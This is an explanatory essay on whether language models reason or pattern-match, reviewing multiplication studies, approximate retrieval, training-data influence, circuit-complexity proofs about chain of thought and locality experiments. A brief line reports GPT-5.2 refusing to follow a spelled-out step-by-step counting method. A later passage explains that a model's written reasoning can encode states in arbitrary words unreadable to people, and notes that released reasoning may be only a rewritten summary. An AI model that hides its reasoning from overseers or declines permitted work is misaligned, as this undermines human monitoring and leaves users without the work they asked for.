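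Planning problems probably have this structure, since one move can affect the outcome in several ways. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why language models have struggled with planning. They tested only synthetic tasks, though, and a model trained on ordinary text may have other methods available. The two they name are using a general property of an operation, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in multiplication, and reusing one operation in different places. Neither counts as pattern matching under their definition, and ordinary arithmetic offers many opportunities to use both.

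### An early test on multiplication

Two years earlier, Dziri, Lu and colleagues had looked for pattern matching in commercial models in *Faith and Fate* (2023). At the time, GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. The researchers drew each calculation as a graph in which every node is a partial result. For 7 × 49, the graph contains 7 × 9 = 63, which gives a last digit of 3 and a carry of 6, then 7 × 4 = 28, then 28 + 6 = 34, and finally 343, made by joining 34 and 3. Larger numbers make the graph deeper and wider.

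The researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions and, in a separate experiment, on questions with the working written out. Both versions were almost perfect on new problems of the kinds they had trained on, and both failed on problems with deeper or wider graphs. The team kept training far past the point where accuracy levelled off, at a cost of $50,000 for the version without working, but the model did no better on the larger problems.

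Dziri and colleagues then checked how often each step in a model's working, along with all the steps leading to it, had occurred in the training data. Steps from correct answers had occurred significantly more often than steps from wrong ones. They concluded that the models were matching "subgraphs", that is, reproducing familiar stretches of calculation instead of applying a general method. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size it hadn't trained on, 82.3% of its correct final answers had at least one error in the working.

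The correlation has more than one explanation. A learner acquiring a genuine procedure would also do best on the steps it had practised most. Dziri and colleagues acknowledged that without access to the models' internal activations, they could establish only a correlation.

*Faith and Fate* also argues that errors must accumulate. If each step goes wrong independently with probability ε, and mistakes rarely cancel out, the chance of getting through n steps is about (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that is about 37%. But the same formula applies to a person working by hand, so it can't distinguish pattern matching from careless calculation. It also assumes that a solver seldom notices and corrects a mistake. The paper is best read now as a study of 2023 models, which came before reasoning models.

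### Approximate retrieval

The best-known advocate of the pattern-matching view is Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who has long worked on automated planning. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) described what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". In his account, a language model rebuilds a probable continuation word by word, rather than returning an exact record as a database does. It therefore mixes pieces of what it has seen and can't guarantee to reproduce any of them whole. He thinks this explains both why models seem creative and why they make up facts.

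Part of his evidence was that GPT-4 became much worse at planning puzzles when his group disguised the names of the objects and actions. He accepted that further training on such puzzles might improve a model's guesses, but said this would only turn planning into a form of retrieval. That makes the hypothesis difficult to refute with test scores, since he could describe any improvement after training as retrieval.

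Reasoning models gave him something new to explain, since they write pages of apparent deliberation and get far better results. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he places approximate retrieval between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. The written tokens, he suggests, fill the context with text that makes a fitting answer more likely to come next. He compares this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter, although related ones may help. In symbols:

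P(answer | question, written tokens) > P(answer | question)

He has two reasons for preferring this to the idea that the tokens record a chain of reasoning. First, given how these models learn, he thinks an accurate step-by-step account should be harder for them to produce than a good guess at the solution. Second, his laboratory found that training a model on incorrect or irrelevant written steps instead of correct ones did not reduce its accuracy on a formal task.

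His group is tentative about how the tokens help the model. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue at length against calling the tokens "thoughts", but they only speculate that the tokens are a scaffold that helps the model fit itself to solutions. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) also calls it speculative to treat the tokens as additions to the prompt.

The hypothesis would explain some odd prompting results, such as why opening with "First," works nearly as well as a full instruction. But the inequality above is true on every account. If the written tokens are genuine reasoning steps, they also make the right answer more likely. The claim specific to approximate retrieval is that the tokens needn't lead logically to the answer, and the inequality doesn't support that.

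Kambhampati acknowledges what the models achieve. According to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026. Kambhampati told the magazine that "we are in wondrous times". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks the model solved it by reasoning as a human would. If the problem was open, the model can't have retrieved a finished proof from its training data. Kambhampati answers that models combine familiar kinds of steps into plausible results, which someone can then verify. That may be so, but then much of the work is in combining the steps, and the word "retrieval" doesn't explain how a model does that.

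### Tracing solutions back to the training data

Most arguments about retrieval rely on what models get right and wrong. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) instead examined the training data of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to find which documents had made the models' answers more likely.

The direct way to find out would be to remove a document, train the model again and see what changes. Doing this for millions of documents is impossible, so the researchers estimated the effect with influence functions:

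influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here ∇L shows how training on the document pushes the parameters, and ∇f shows how changes in the parameters affect f, a measure of how probable the model's answer is. The matrix H describes how the overall training penalty curves around the final parameters, and its inverse converts the document's push into an estimate of how far the parameters would move.

Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents in this way for 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions per model. The factual questions covered facts such as the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations, and the models wrote out their steps. If the models reasoned by retrieving answers, the top-ranked documents should contain those answers, or at least the answers to the separate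 steps.

Among the factual questions that the models got right, Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the top 500 documents for 55% with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the reasoning questions, they found it for two questions (7%) with the smaller model and none with the larger. Some answers were in the sample but ranked lower. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, the researchers found a document outside the top 500 that contained the answer to one of the steps.

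Text that showed how to do the calculation did rank highly. For the slope questions, documents with a formula or code for computing a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. The same documents tended to help with different questions of the same type. When two questions had the same format and method but different numbers, the correlation between their influence scores was often around 0.9. For pairs of factual questions, the correlation averaged 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger. Ruis had started the project expecting to find that the models relied on retrieval.

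The study covered only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training data, so it could have missed rare documents that mattered most for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the top documents were so clearly relevant and partly because control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly didn't produce the same correlations. The study also left out the later training on example conversations, and its problems were very easy, with numbers no larger than 20 in the two-step sums.

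I think the study is good evidence against the idea that models look up the answer to each step, but much weaker evidence against pattern matching as Chang and colleagues use the term. A learner that has seen many slope calculations and puts new numbers in the right places would also depend on documents that show the procedure. Some of the similarity between questions came from formatting, since the correlation dropped to 0.55 for one pair with the same task in a different layout. Ruis and colleagues also found no sign that documents about one type of problem, such as equations, helped with another, such as slopes, so the skill is narrower than the phrase "general reasoning" suggests.

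Some training data may have broader effects. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn better from ordinary language, code and mathematics if they first train on abstract, structured data with no real-world content. This benefit can't come from familiar solutions, because the abstract data contain none. However, the result doesn't show what method the models later use on a word problem.

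### What would count against it

If models match patterns, their accuracy on a problem should depend on how strongly the training data support the necessary substitutions. Two problems with the same number of steps could then differ greatly in difficulty, and a model should do badly on an easy method that it has rarely seen. If the matching is approximate retrieval, written steps should also help even when they don't lead logically to the answer. If changing a 408 to 418 in the middle of a solution reliably moved the final answer from 369 to 379, that would be hard to reconcile with the idea that written steps only help the model retrieve an answer.

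Reliable success outside coverage would count against the view. Success on a new problem is not enough, because 17, 24, 39 was new to the learner in the example and a single swap solved it. Researchers can test for success outside coverage in a small model whose training data they control, but not in a commercial one, because few outsiders can see the data and coverage is defined only for fixed-length inputs with single-token answers. Tests on large models therefore have to use rough substitutes, such as disguised or larger versions of familiar puzzles.

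People who hold the view also have to say beforehand what they would count as something other than pattern matching. Suppose a model had learned the product of 17 and 24 only in that order, and then multiplied 24 by 17 correctly because it had learned from other numbers that order does not matter. Chang and colleagues would count that as going beyond pattern matching. If someone called the rule about order one more pattern, no test result could contradict their view.

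## The case that written steps are computation

The main opposing argument starts from the limits on what a model can compute in a single forward pass. Complexity theorists have proved that writing out steps lifts those limits. If a model solves a problem beyond those limits after writing out steps, the steps must have been part of the computation, regardless of what the model learned from its training text.

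### Five cups

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. A prompt lists twenty swaps, each exchanging the cups in two positions, and asks for the final order. If the first three swaps are positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 2, a model that works in steps can write the order after each swap, starting with CBADE, CEADB and ECADB.

Five cups can stand in 120 different orders, and there are ten pairs of positions to swap. To write each line, the model needs only the latest order and the next swap, so a table with 120 × 10 = 1,200 entries covers every case. There are 10²⁰ possible lists of twenty swaps, and a model that looked up whole lists would need an entry for each one. The 1,200-entry table is enough to solve all of them, as well as lists of two hundred swaps.

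The short table is enough because each written order is a state, a summary of the work so far that contains everything needed to continue. Once the model has written ECADB, the first three swaps no longer matter. Specifying one of 120 orders takes about 7 bits, which a single token can encode.

A pattern matcher could learn every entry of this table from examples. People who call the steps computation can accept this because their claim is about the chain of lookups, where each lookup starts from the previous result. An ordinary computer also runs long programs by repeating a small set of fixed operations.

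### What one pass can compute

A model that answers at once has to fit all twenty swaps into one pass, but it can combine them in parallel. Any two rearrangements in a row have the same effect as one of the 120 possible rearrangements. With a table of all 120 × 120 = 14,400 combinations, the model could merge the twenty swaps into ten, then five, three, two and one, which takes five rounds. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds and a million would take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but the number of layers in a transformer stays the same.

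Theorists make this precise with circuits. A circuit is a fixed network of gates that turns input bits into output bits, and its depth is the longest path from an input to an output. Gates at the same level can work at once, but each level has to wait for the one below, so depth measures how long the circuit takes to run.

| Class | Machine | Time for an input of length n | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
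| TC⁰ | Gates that read any number of inputs, including majority gates | A fixed number of levels | Multiplying two numbers, sorting |
| NC¹ | Gates that read two inputs | Levels grow like log n | Tracking five cups |
| P | Any ordinary program | Steps grow no faster than some power of n | Solving linear equations |

A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count. In TC⁰ and NC¹, the number of gates may grow no faster than some power of n. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and every problem in NC¹ is also in P.

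In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) build on their earlier proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers without writing steps. The sums, products and divisions inside each layer fit into circuits of fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers has a fixed total depth. A longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, places essentially all known results for transformers without written steps in the same class.

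David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking rearrangements of five objects, such as the cups, is as hard as any problem in NC¹, since a fixed-depth circuit can translate every other problem in the class into it. (Tracking four objects is easier and stays within TC⁰.) A transformer that answers at once could therefore track five cups through lists of any length only if TC⁰ and NC¹ were the same class. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it.

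### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it may write. If the number of steps grows only like log n, the model gains very little. With about n steps, it can run any procedure that reads its input from left to right and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Tracking the cups is one such procedure. If the number of steps may grow like any power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P.

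"Exactly" needs a proof in each direction. One direction is easy, because an ordinary computer can run the transformer, and a polynomial number of passes takes polynomial time. For the other, Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. The transformer's text stores the tape only as a history of changes, with each token recording one step of the machine: its new internal state, the symbol it wrote, and the direction it moved. To produce the next token, the transformer adds up all the recorded moves to find the machine's current position on the tape. It then uses attention to find the most recent token that wrote to that cell, and a feed-forward block looks up what the machine does next.

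Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with circuits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. In their construction, each written token is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the two earlier values that the gate needs, and the feed-forward block combines them, so T written steps are enough to run any circuit with T gates. Merrill and Sabharwal report that earlier in 2023, Feng and colleagues showed that written steps let transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without them.

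Li and colleagues also explain why a very short chain adds so little. If each step were a 0 or a 1, T steps would allow 2ᵀ possible chains. When T is log₂ n, there are only n chains, so a wide circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. A longer chain has far too many possibilities to try at once, so the model has to work through it in order.

The researchers tested the theory by training small transformers on rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements did far better. To check whether written steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from during training, the researchers also trained models with every intermediate arrangement as a target, but still required them to answer without writing anything first. These models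 couldn't solve the task well either.

### Why blank tokens are not enough

Blank tokens before the answer also add runs through the layers, but they can extend what a transformer solves only up to a limit. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer allowed to add a polynomial number of blank tokens to its input solves exactly the problems in TC⁰, so such padding cannot take it outside that class.

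This is because the content of a blank is known in advance. A thousand blanks can go through the layers at the same time, since no blank's content depends on what the model computed at another. The extra positions help with a problem that splits into many independent parts. In the cups example, blanks could hold more of the pairs that the model merges in a single round, but they couldn't add a round. A written CEADB is different because it feeds a result from the top of the network back in at the bottom.

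*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that results of this kind hold across different attention types and model widths, as long as the model has enough memory at each token to tell positions apart. But if the model stores numbers at a precision that stays fixed as the text grows, padding reaches only AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits lack majority gates and therefore can't count.

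Running the same layers repeatedly does add rounds. The 2025 padding paper proves that a padded transformer gains depth as the number of loops grows, and about log n loops would be enough for the cups. Some results favour loops over text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer can carry out any deterministic computation that a written chain can, in the same number of iterations. In these proofs, the extra power comes from feeding results back into the layers, which can be done with or without text.

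### A chain inside a trained model

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained small transformers in a controlled setting rather than constructing them on paper. Training produced a specialized attention mechanism for repeating a step, which they named an "iteration head". They followed how it emerged, traced how it worked down to individual attention patterns, and measured how much the skill transferred between tasks.

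*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an iteration head that attends to tokens the model has already written and carries interim results forward. On a counting task, for instance, the head attends to "Step 4" as the model produces "Step 5". Pan and colleagues compare this to a recurrent neural network, an older design that updates a hidden state each time it reads a token, except that here the state is in the text. For the cups, a model would need one lookup to find the latest order, another to find the next swap, and a feed-forward block that holds the table.

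*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a chain of written steps contributes. The researchers trained small transformers to combine lists of rearrangements of five objects, using only the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. This task is as hard as the one using all 120. Models that wrote the running result after each item were right every time, on lists of up to 128 items. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, the same models' accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing among 60 possibilities.

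Models trained to answer without a chain could track only about 8 items in the list with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. Each doubling of the layers multiplied this limit by a little under four. The models had received the correct running result at every position during training, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain these limits.

This is the best evidence that a trained transformer can use a chain to compute an answer. Other explanations are unlikely because knowing the answer for one list gives a model almost no information about the answer for another. But the task is artificial, and the researchers chose the chain's format.

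### How many steps a task needs

If written steps are computation, some tasks should require a minimum number of tokens, however the steps are worded. The enumeration argument already shows that any problem outside TC⁰ needs a chain that grows faster than log n, which is a weak minimum.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, proved stronger minimums using a different idealization, one that limits how much information can move through the model. Imagine cutting the text in two at any point. To produce the next token, the model may use everything after the cut, but from before the cut it gets only a short summary of fixed size and a fixed number of tokens that it looks up. Under these rules, three tasks need a number of written tokens at least proportional to the size of the input:

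- deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s than 0s
- deciding whether some two numbers in a list combine with the last one to give a multiple of a given number
- deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links.

The proofs rely on two inputs that the model can't tell apart. There are more possible first halves of an input than short summaries, so two different first halves must share a summary. Tomlinson and colleagues choose these halves so that the model also looks up the same tokens in both at every step of its chain. The model then writes the same chain and gives the same answer for both inputs, although the correct answers differ. It can avoid this only if its chain grows with the input.

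Some tasks need a chain, but a shorter one. If each entry in a list gives the position of another entry, and the task is to follow these positions for a set number of jumps, the chain needs only as many tokens as there are jumps, however long the list is.

The researchers ran the three tasks on GPT-5.2, with up to 101 items. With reasoning turned off, its accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the input. They also turned off its built-in reasoning and had it write visible steps within a word limit. On the second and third tasks, 50 or 100 words closed only part of the gap. Two hundred words were enough for near-perfect accuracy at the largest size, fewer than its built-in reasoning used. On the first task, GPT-5.2 often refused to count one digit at a time or jumped straight to a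 wrong total, even when the prompt spelled out the step-by-step method.

These minimum chain lengths also depend heavily on the idealization. Comparing the number of 1s and 0s takes a single majority gate, which makes it one of the easiest problems in TC⁰, but it needs a long chain under Tomlinson and colleagues' rules. The reverse is true of the cups. The only information that has to cross any cut is which of 120 orders the cups are in, so Tomlinson and colleagues' rules allow a model to solve the task without a chain. The TC⁰ theory limits depth, while theirs limits the flow of information, and a real model presumably has trouble with both. Bavandpour and colleagues (2025) use a third idealization, in which each attention head looks at just one position. Deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s then needs a chain proportional to the length of the input, though it is easy under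 Tomlinson and colleagues' rules.

### From the proofs to real models

The limits on a single pass apply to every transformer that meets the assumptions, regardless of how it was trained. The results about what written steps make possible are much weaker because they show only that suitable parameters exist, as does Qiu and colleagues' proof about prompts. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this doesn't imply that a model can learn to use its steps well. The constructions also use idealized attention, which spreads its weight evenly over some tokens and ignores the rest, and a slightly non-standard way of rescaling vectors between layers.

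Experiments by He and colleagues contain good examples of the gap. One task is to combine rearrangements of a kind that a fixed-depth circuit can handle at any length. Without a chain, the trained models got only a quarter of the long lists right, because training didn't produce the circuit. Other models, trained to write down only some of the running results, stayed at chance. Depth can't have been the obstacle for those that had to combine only a few items per step, since a four-layer model could follow about 30 items without writing anything.

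They then gave the task to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters as a puzzle about turning an object. The prompt included a full table of where each turn leads from each of the 60 orientations. With its full chain of thought, the largest model got 62% right after four turns and 29% after eight. Without a chain, no model exceeded 3%. He and colleagues present this as confirmation of their theory, but combining four turns takes just two rounds of merging, far below such a model's limit. The models did equally badly without a chain on versions of the puzzle that a fixed-depth circuit can solve. Their failure seems to come from what they had learned, and so do their errors with the chain, since each step only required looking up an entry in the table.

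Depth is also a poor explanation for most everyday gains from written steps. The theorems apply as inputs grow without limit. If each round of merging took two layers, a model with 100 layers would have 50 rounds, enough in principle for 2⁵⁰ swaps, or about 10¹⁵, which is more than any prompt contains. Large models need written steps to track the cups because they haven't learned the merging method, or haven't learned to use it reliably, and the short table is much easier to learn.

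The argument also relies on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If they are the same, a fixed-depth circuit could track the cups. A different assumption about precision avoids this problem. The TC⁰ results let a model store its numbers more precisely as the text gets longer, whereas real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with fixed precision, which rounds after every addition, stays within AC⁰ when it answers immediately. Mathematicians have known for decades that AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s. The coin-flipping task from the early prompting experiments is the same problem, because the model has to know whether the coin has turned over an odd number of times. The advantage of written steps is therefore proved for these models, although again only for inputs that are long enough.

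Another result needs no conjecture and allows for a model's actual size. As *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes it, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with L layers can't apply L functions in sequence within one pass if

H · d · p ≤ n^(1/2⁴ᴸ)

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the length of the vectors each head uses, p is the number of bits per number, and n is the length of the prompt. Suppose a model has only two layers, with H · d = 1,000 and p = 16. The left side is 16,000 and the exponent on the right is 1/256, so the theorem applies only to prompts of more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ tokens. The 2026 paper says it is unknown whether the limit has any bearing on ordinary benchmarks, whose prompts run to a few thousand tokens at most. On these numbers it has none.

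### Steps that nobody can read

None of the proofs require the steps to make sense to a person. In the cups example, a model could use "teapot" for CBADE, "Tuesday" for CEADB, and a different arbitrary word for each of the other 118 orders. The table would still have 1,200 entries and the answers would still be right, but a reader would see only a string of unrelated words. Merrill told Quanta Magazine that there is no guarantee a chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense.

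This makes the view harder to refute with examples of nonsensical steps, such as the irrelevant ones on which Kambhampati's group trained a model, because text that looks irrelevant could still carry a state. But the theory limits how irrelevant the text can be. He and colleagues proved that if a single pass could have written a chain from the question alone, that chain can't raise accuracy above what a fixed-depth circuit could reach without it. On a task like the cups, with a long enough list, a useful chain has to contain results that depend on earlier results, though they may be encoded.

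Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes much further, claiming that the company's model solved the unit distance problem by reasoning as a human would. He dismissed the idea that outside software had checked the steps, since people don't use a proof checker when they reason. He also said that anyone could look at the chain of thought because OpenAI had released it. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI had released a rewritten summary of it, which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model, and that the company has kept the raw chains of its reasoning models private since 2024.

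The theorems aren't enough to establish Bubeck's claim. They would also hold for a model that kept track of the cups by writing "teapot" and "Tuesday", which isn't how a person does it. A readable proof is some evidence that the model's steps resemble a mathematician's, but a summary that people have rewritten is poor evidence of what the model wrote while working.

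## The case that the difference is one of degree

Both descriptions so far fit a model that tracks five cups by chaining learned table entries. Some researchers conclude that pattern matching and reasoning lie on one scale, and that systems differ in how large their patterns are and how many they chain to reach an answer. Researchers can vary these quantities in small models and measure the effects.

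### Joining what the training text keeps apart

Thinking a problem through brings in no new facts, so it isn't obvious why it should improve an answer. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) look for the reason in how training text groups facts. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital but is unlikely to mention the city's climate, which the page on Paris describes. A model trained on such pages learns strong links between France and Paris and between Paris and its climate, but no direct link between France and that climate. If the model first writes that the capital of France is Paris, it can then predict the climate from "Paris".

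In symbols, the model replaces a direct estimate of C given A with a sum over the possible values of an intermediate fact B:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A)

This is valid if A gives no further information about C once B is known. Suppose B is true 90% of the time when A is true, and C is true 90% of the time when B is true and 10% of the time when B is false. When A is true, the probability of C is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

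A learner that has never seen A and C in the same text has no evidence about the pair, so its direct estimate might be 0.5. Its estimates for the other pairs may also be too close to 0.5, say 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.2 instead of 0.1. Chaining them gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is still below the true value of 0.82 but much closer to it. Prystawski and colleagues proved that chaining gives an idealized learner this advantage, which they call the "reasoning gap", whenever the facts form a chain and the training data show only neighbouring pairs.

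They looked for the gap in real networks by training small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. Each training text gave the values of a cluster of closely related variables, but 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. They then had the models predict one variable in such a pair from the other. The models were much more accurate when they could first write down values for other variables, which they chose themselves.

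Writing down randomly chosen, irrelevant variables didn't help. Intermediate steps also helped little if the training texts listed nearly all the variables together, or if they grouped variables that had little influence on each other. For related pairs that had appeared together in the clustered texts, the model's immediate answers were almost perfect. The same network could therefore answer some questions immediately and others only in steps, depending on which variables had appeared together in its training texts.

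Every link in these chains is a statistical association that a pattern matcher could learn, although no training text contains a whole chain. However, the worlds in the experiment have no general rules. Prystawski and colleagues leave open how abstract principles, which people often use to reason, would affect the results.

### Few edges, many paths

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, treat locality as a matter of degree. They consider text in which the next token depends only on the last c tokens. If c is small, a model can learn short transitions and chain them, which they call step-by-step reasoning. If c is large, the model has to take in a long stretch of text at once, which they call pattern recognition.

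They represent the transitions with a de Bruijn graph, a kind of diagram that biologists also use to assemble genomes. Each node is a string of c tokens. When the model adds a token, the oldest one drops out of the string, and an edge leads to the new string. With only two tokens, a and b, and c = 2, the graph has four nodes and eight edges:

| Last two tokens | After adding a | After adding b |
|---|---|---|
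| aa | aa | ab |
| ab | ba | bb |
| ba | aa | ab |
| bb | ba | bb |

There are more than a million texts of 20 tokens, and every one is a path along these eight edges. The ten-token text "aaababbbaa" already uses all eight. Each additional token doubles the number of possible paths, but they are all built from the same eight edges.

In a real task only some edges are valid steps, and a solution has to end. Nadgir and colleagues therefore remove edges until no path can loop and every path leads from a starting string to an answer. They proved that if a learner sees randomly chosen paths, the average number it needs to meet every edge in all but a fraction ε of the paths is at most

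E / ε

where E is the number of edges. With 20 tokens and c = 2, their formulas give a graph with at most 4,200 edges and at least 601 million paths. At most 84,000 samples would then be enough, on average, to cover 95% of the paths. Paths of up to five steps include every edge, even though the longest path has at least 34 steps. A learner that has seen only short solutions could therefore put together much longer ones.

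Small transformers behaved much as the theory predicts. The number of training samples they needed grew in proportion to the number of edges. Some gave a reasonable probability to more than 95% of the possible paths after training on as few as one in a hundred billion of them.

The researchers also disguised the tokens with a code that changed every few positions. This left the underlying graph unchanged but made each edge look different in different parts of the text. The number of samples the transformers needed rose with the number of visibly different transitions, whereas it would have stayed the same if they had worked out the code. The models had learned to chain the transitions as they appeared in the text, so even at the step-by-step end of the scale, each step was a learned pattern.

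### Equations with and without a running result

A model can keep c small on almost any task by regularly writing down a state. Nadgir and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, to solve equations such as

−4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122

One version learned to write each operation and the resulting equation. For example, it would subtract 10 from both sides to get −4(2x + 13) = −132, then divide both sides by −4 to get 2x + 13 = 33, and continue until it reached x = 10. Another learned to write only the operations, followed by the answer. A third learned to answer immediately. Each version was trained on 50,000 problems.

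The researchers also replaced some of the model's operations with random ones, such as adding 5 to both sides, with a fixed chance of doing so at each step. This doesn't change the equation's solution, but the model has to continue from the altered equation. The last two columns below show results for a 20% chance at each step, on test sets of 1,000 problems.

| What the model writes | Accuracy, undisturbed | Correct answers, 20% chance | Of these, with a detour |
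|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and equations | 0.973 | 333 | about 88 |
| Operations only | 0.587 | 473 | about 309 |
| Only the answer | 0.564 | – | – |

Writing the equation after every step greatly improved accuracy. More training text alone doesn't explain the gain, because the result was nearly the same when the version that did this trained on about half as many problems to equalize the number of tokens. Its accuracy also held up on problems with as many as 12 operations, the most it had seen in training, whereas versions that rarely wrote the equation got worse quickly as problems grew longer.

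The operations alone added almost nothing. Nadgir and colleagues take this as a sign of pattern recognition, but a simpler explanation is that a list of operations contains no intermediate results, so the model still has to do most of the arithmetic in the pass that produces the answer. People who think written steps are computation would also expect this result.

Comparing answers with the working that led to them gives better evidence. Without disturbances, 16.6% of the operations-only version's correct answers followed a list of operations that doesn't solve the equation. With disturbances, the share rose as high as 35%. For the version that wrote every equation, the share was zero without disturbances and never more than 3% with them. That version mostly depended on its working, while the operations-only version could often reach the correct answer without it.

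In another test, the researchers gave models a correct partial solution and then inserted an equation from a different problem. Models that wrote the equation often ignored the original problem and correctly solved the one the equation came from. This is evidence against the idea that the written text only helps the model recall what it has memorized.

The same habit made these models fragile. If a model works from its last written equation, an error there carries into every later step. Models that wrote the equation less often were more likely to recover from a mistake, apparently because they still drew on the original problem. Some of the fragility may come from unfamiliar arithmetic. The researchers had designed the training problems to limit fractions, so a model could fail on a step such as dividing 64 = −12x − 44 by 5, which produces 64/5 = −12x/5 − 44/5.

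All the versions started from the same model and learned from the same kinds of problems, but some came to rely on their written steps far more than others. This is the strongest evidence for a difference of degree, because the researchers produced this variation by changing only how often the written steps included a state. They recommend a moderate frequency as a compromise between accuracy and robustness.

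### Stories and short memories

Equations suit this method unusually well because each one completely summarizes the work so far. Nadgir and colleagues also tried stories in which people enter and leave rooms, move objects and tell each other things. In a short example, Nicholas puts a harmonica in a canvas bag and leaves the room, Julia moves it to a leather pouch, and the model must say where Nicholas will look for it. The actual stories had 20 actions and several objects.

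A model that restated each line and then recorded where things were and what the relevant people believed got 86.6% of the questions right, with a median of 852 tokens of working. To check that length wasn't responsible, the researchers trained another version to restate each line and describe only what had just changed. It wrote a median of 648 tokens and got 43.8% right, which is close to guessing, since about three-quarters of the questions they generated have only two possible answers. The difference of about 200 tokens is unlikely to explain such a gap. A version that quoted only the key sentences of the story got 69.4% right with a median of 38 tokens.

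These experiments show what a model does after training on program-written solutions in a fixed format. To see whether ordinary reasoning has the same structure, the researchers limited the attention of two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, to the prompt and the most recent tokens. The table gives the window each model needed to reach 75% of its normal accuracy on three tests: GSM8K; MATH-500, a harder mathematics test; and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.

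| Test | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Typical length of correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70 tokens | 40 tokens | over 992 |
| MATH-500 | 400 tokens | 400 tokens | over 4,027 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 900 tokens | 600 tokens | over 6,054 |

When Qwen3-14B could attend to the same number of earlier tokens but the researchers picked them at random, it kept 0%, 2% and 27% of its normal accuracy. Random selection is a fairly weak baseline, because a model that can't attend to its last few words will struggle to write a sentence.

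The results suggest that much of a long solution depends mainly on what comes shortly before it, but they don't show that the recent tokens contain a full state. The model could always attend to the question, so it could recompute a lost result from it. An attention window also limits only what a token can attend to directly. The stored keys and values of recent tokens may carry information from earlier tokens, and with dozens of layers that information can come from well beyond the window.

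The work is a preprint, and its training experiments used artificial tasks and one model with 1.5 billion parameters. How often the training data of commercial models include a usable state is unknown, so those models can't yet be placed on the scale.

### Three influences on one answer

If models combine several methods, a well-chosen task should reveal each of them. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "egg" becomes "hjj", and moving each letter back three places decodes it. A model could follow this simple procedure, but it could also get some answers right in other ways.

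| If the model relies on | Accuracy should |
|---|---|
| Memorized examples | jump at a shift of 13, which is by far the most common shift on the internet |
| Which words are probable | be higher when the decoded text is a likely one |
| Counting letter by letter, with slips | fall as the number of places to count grows |

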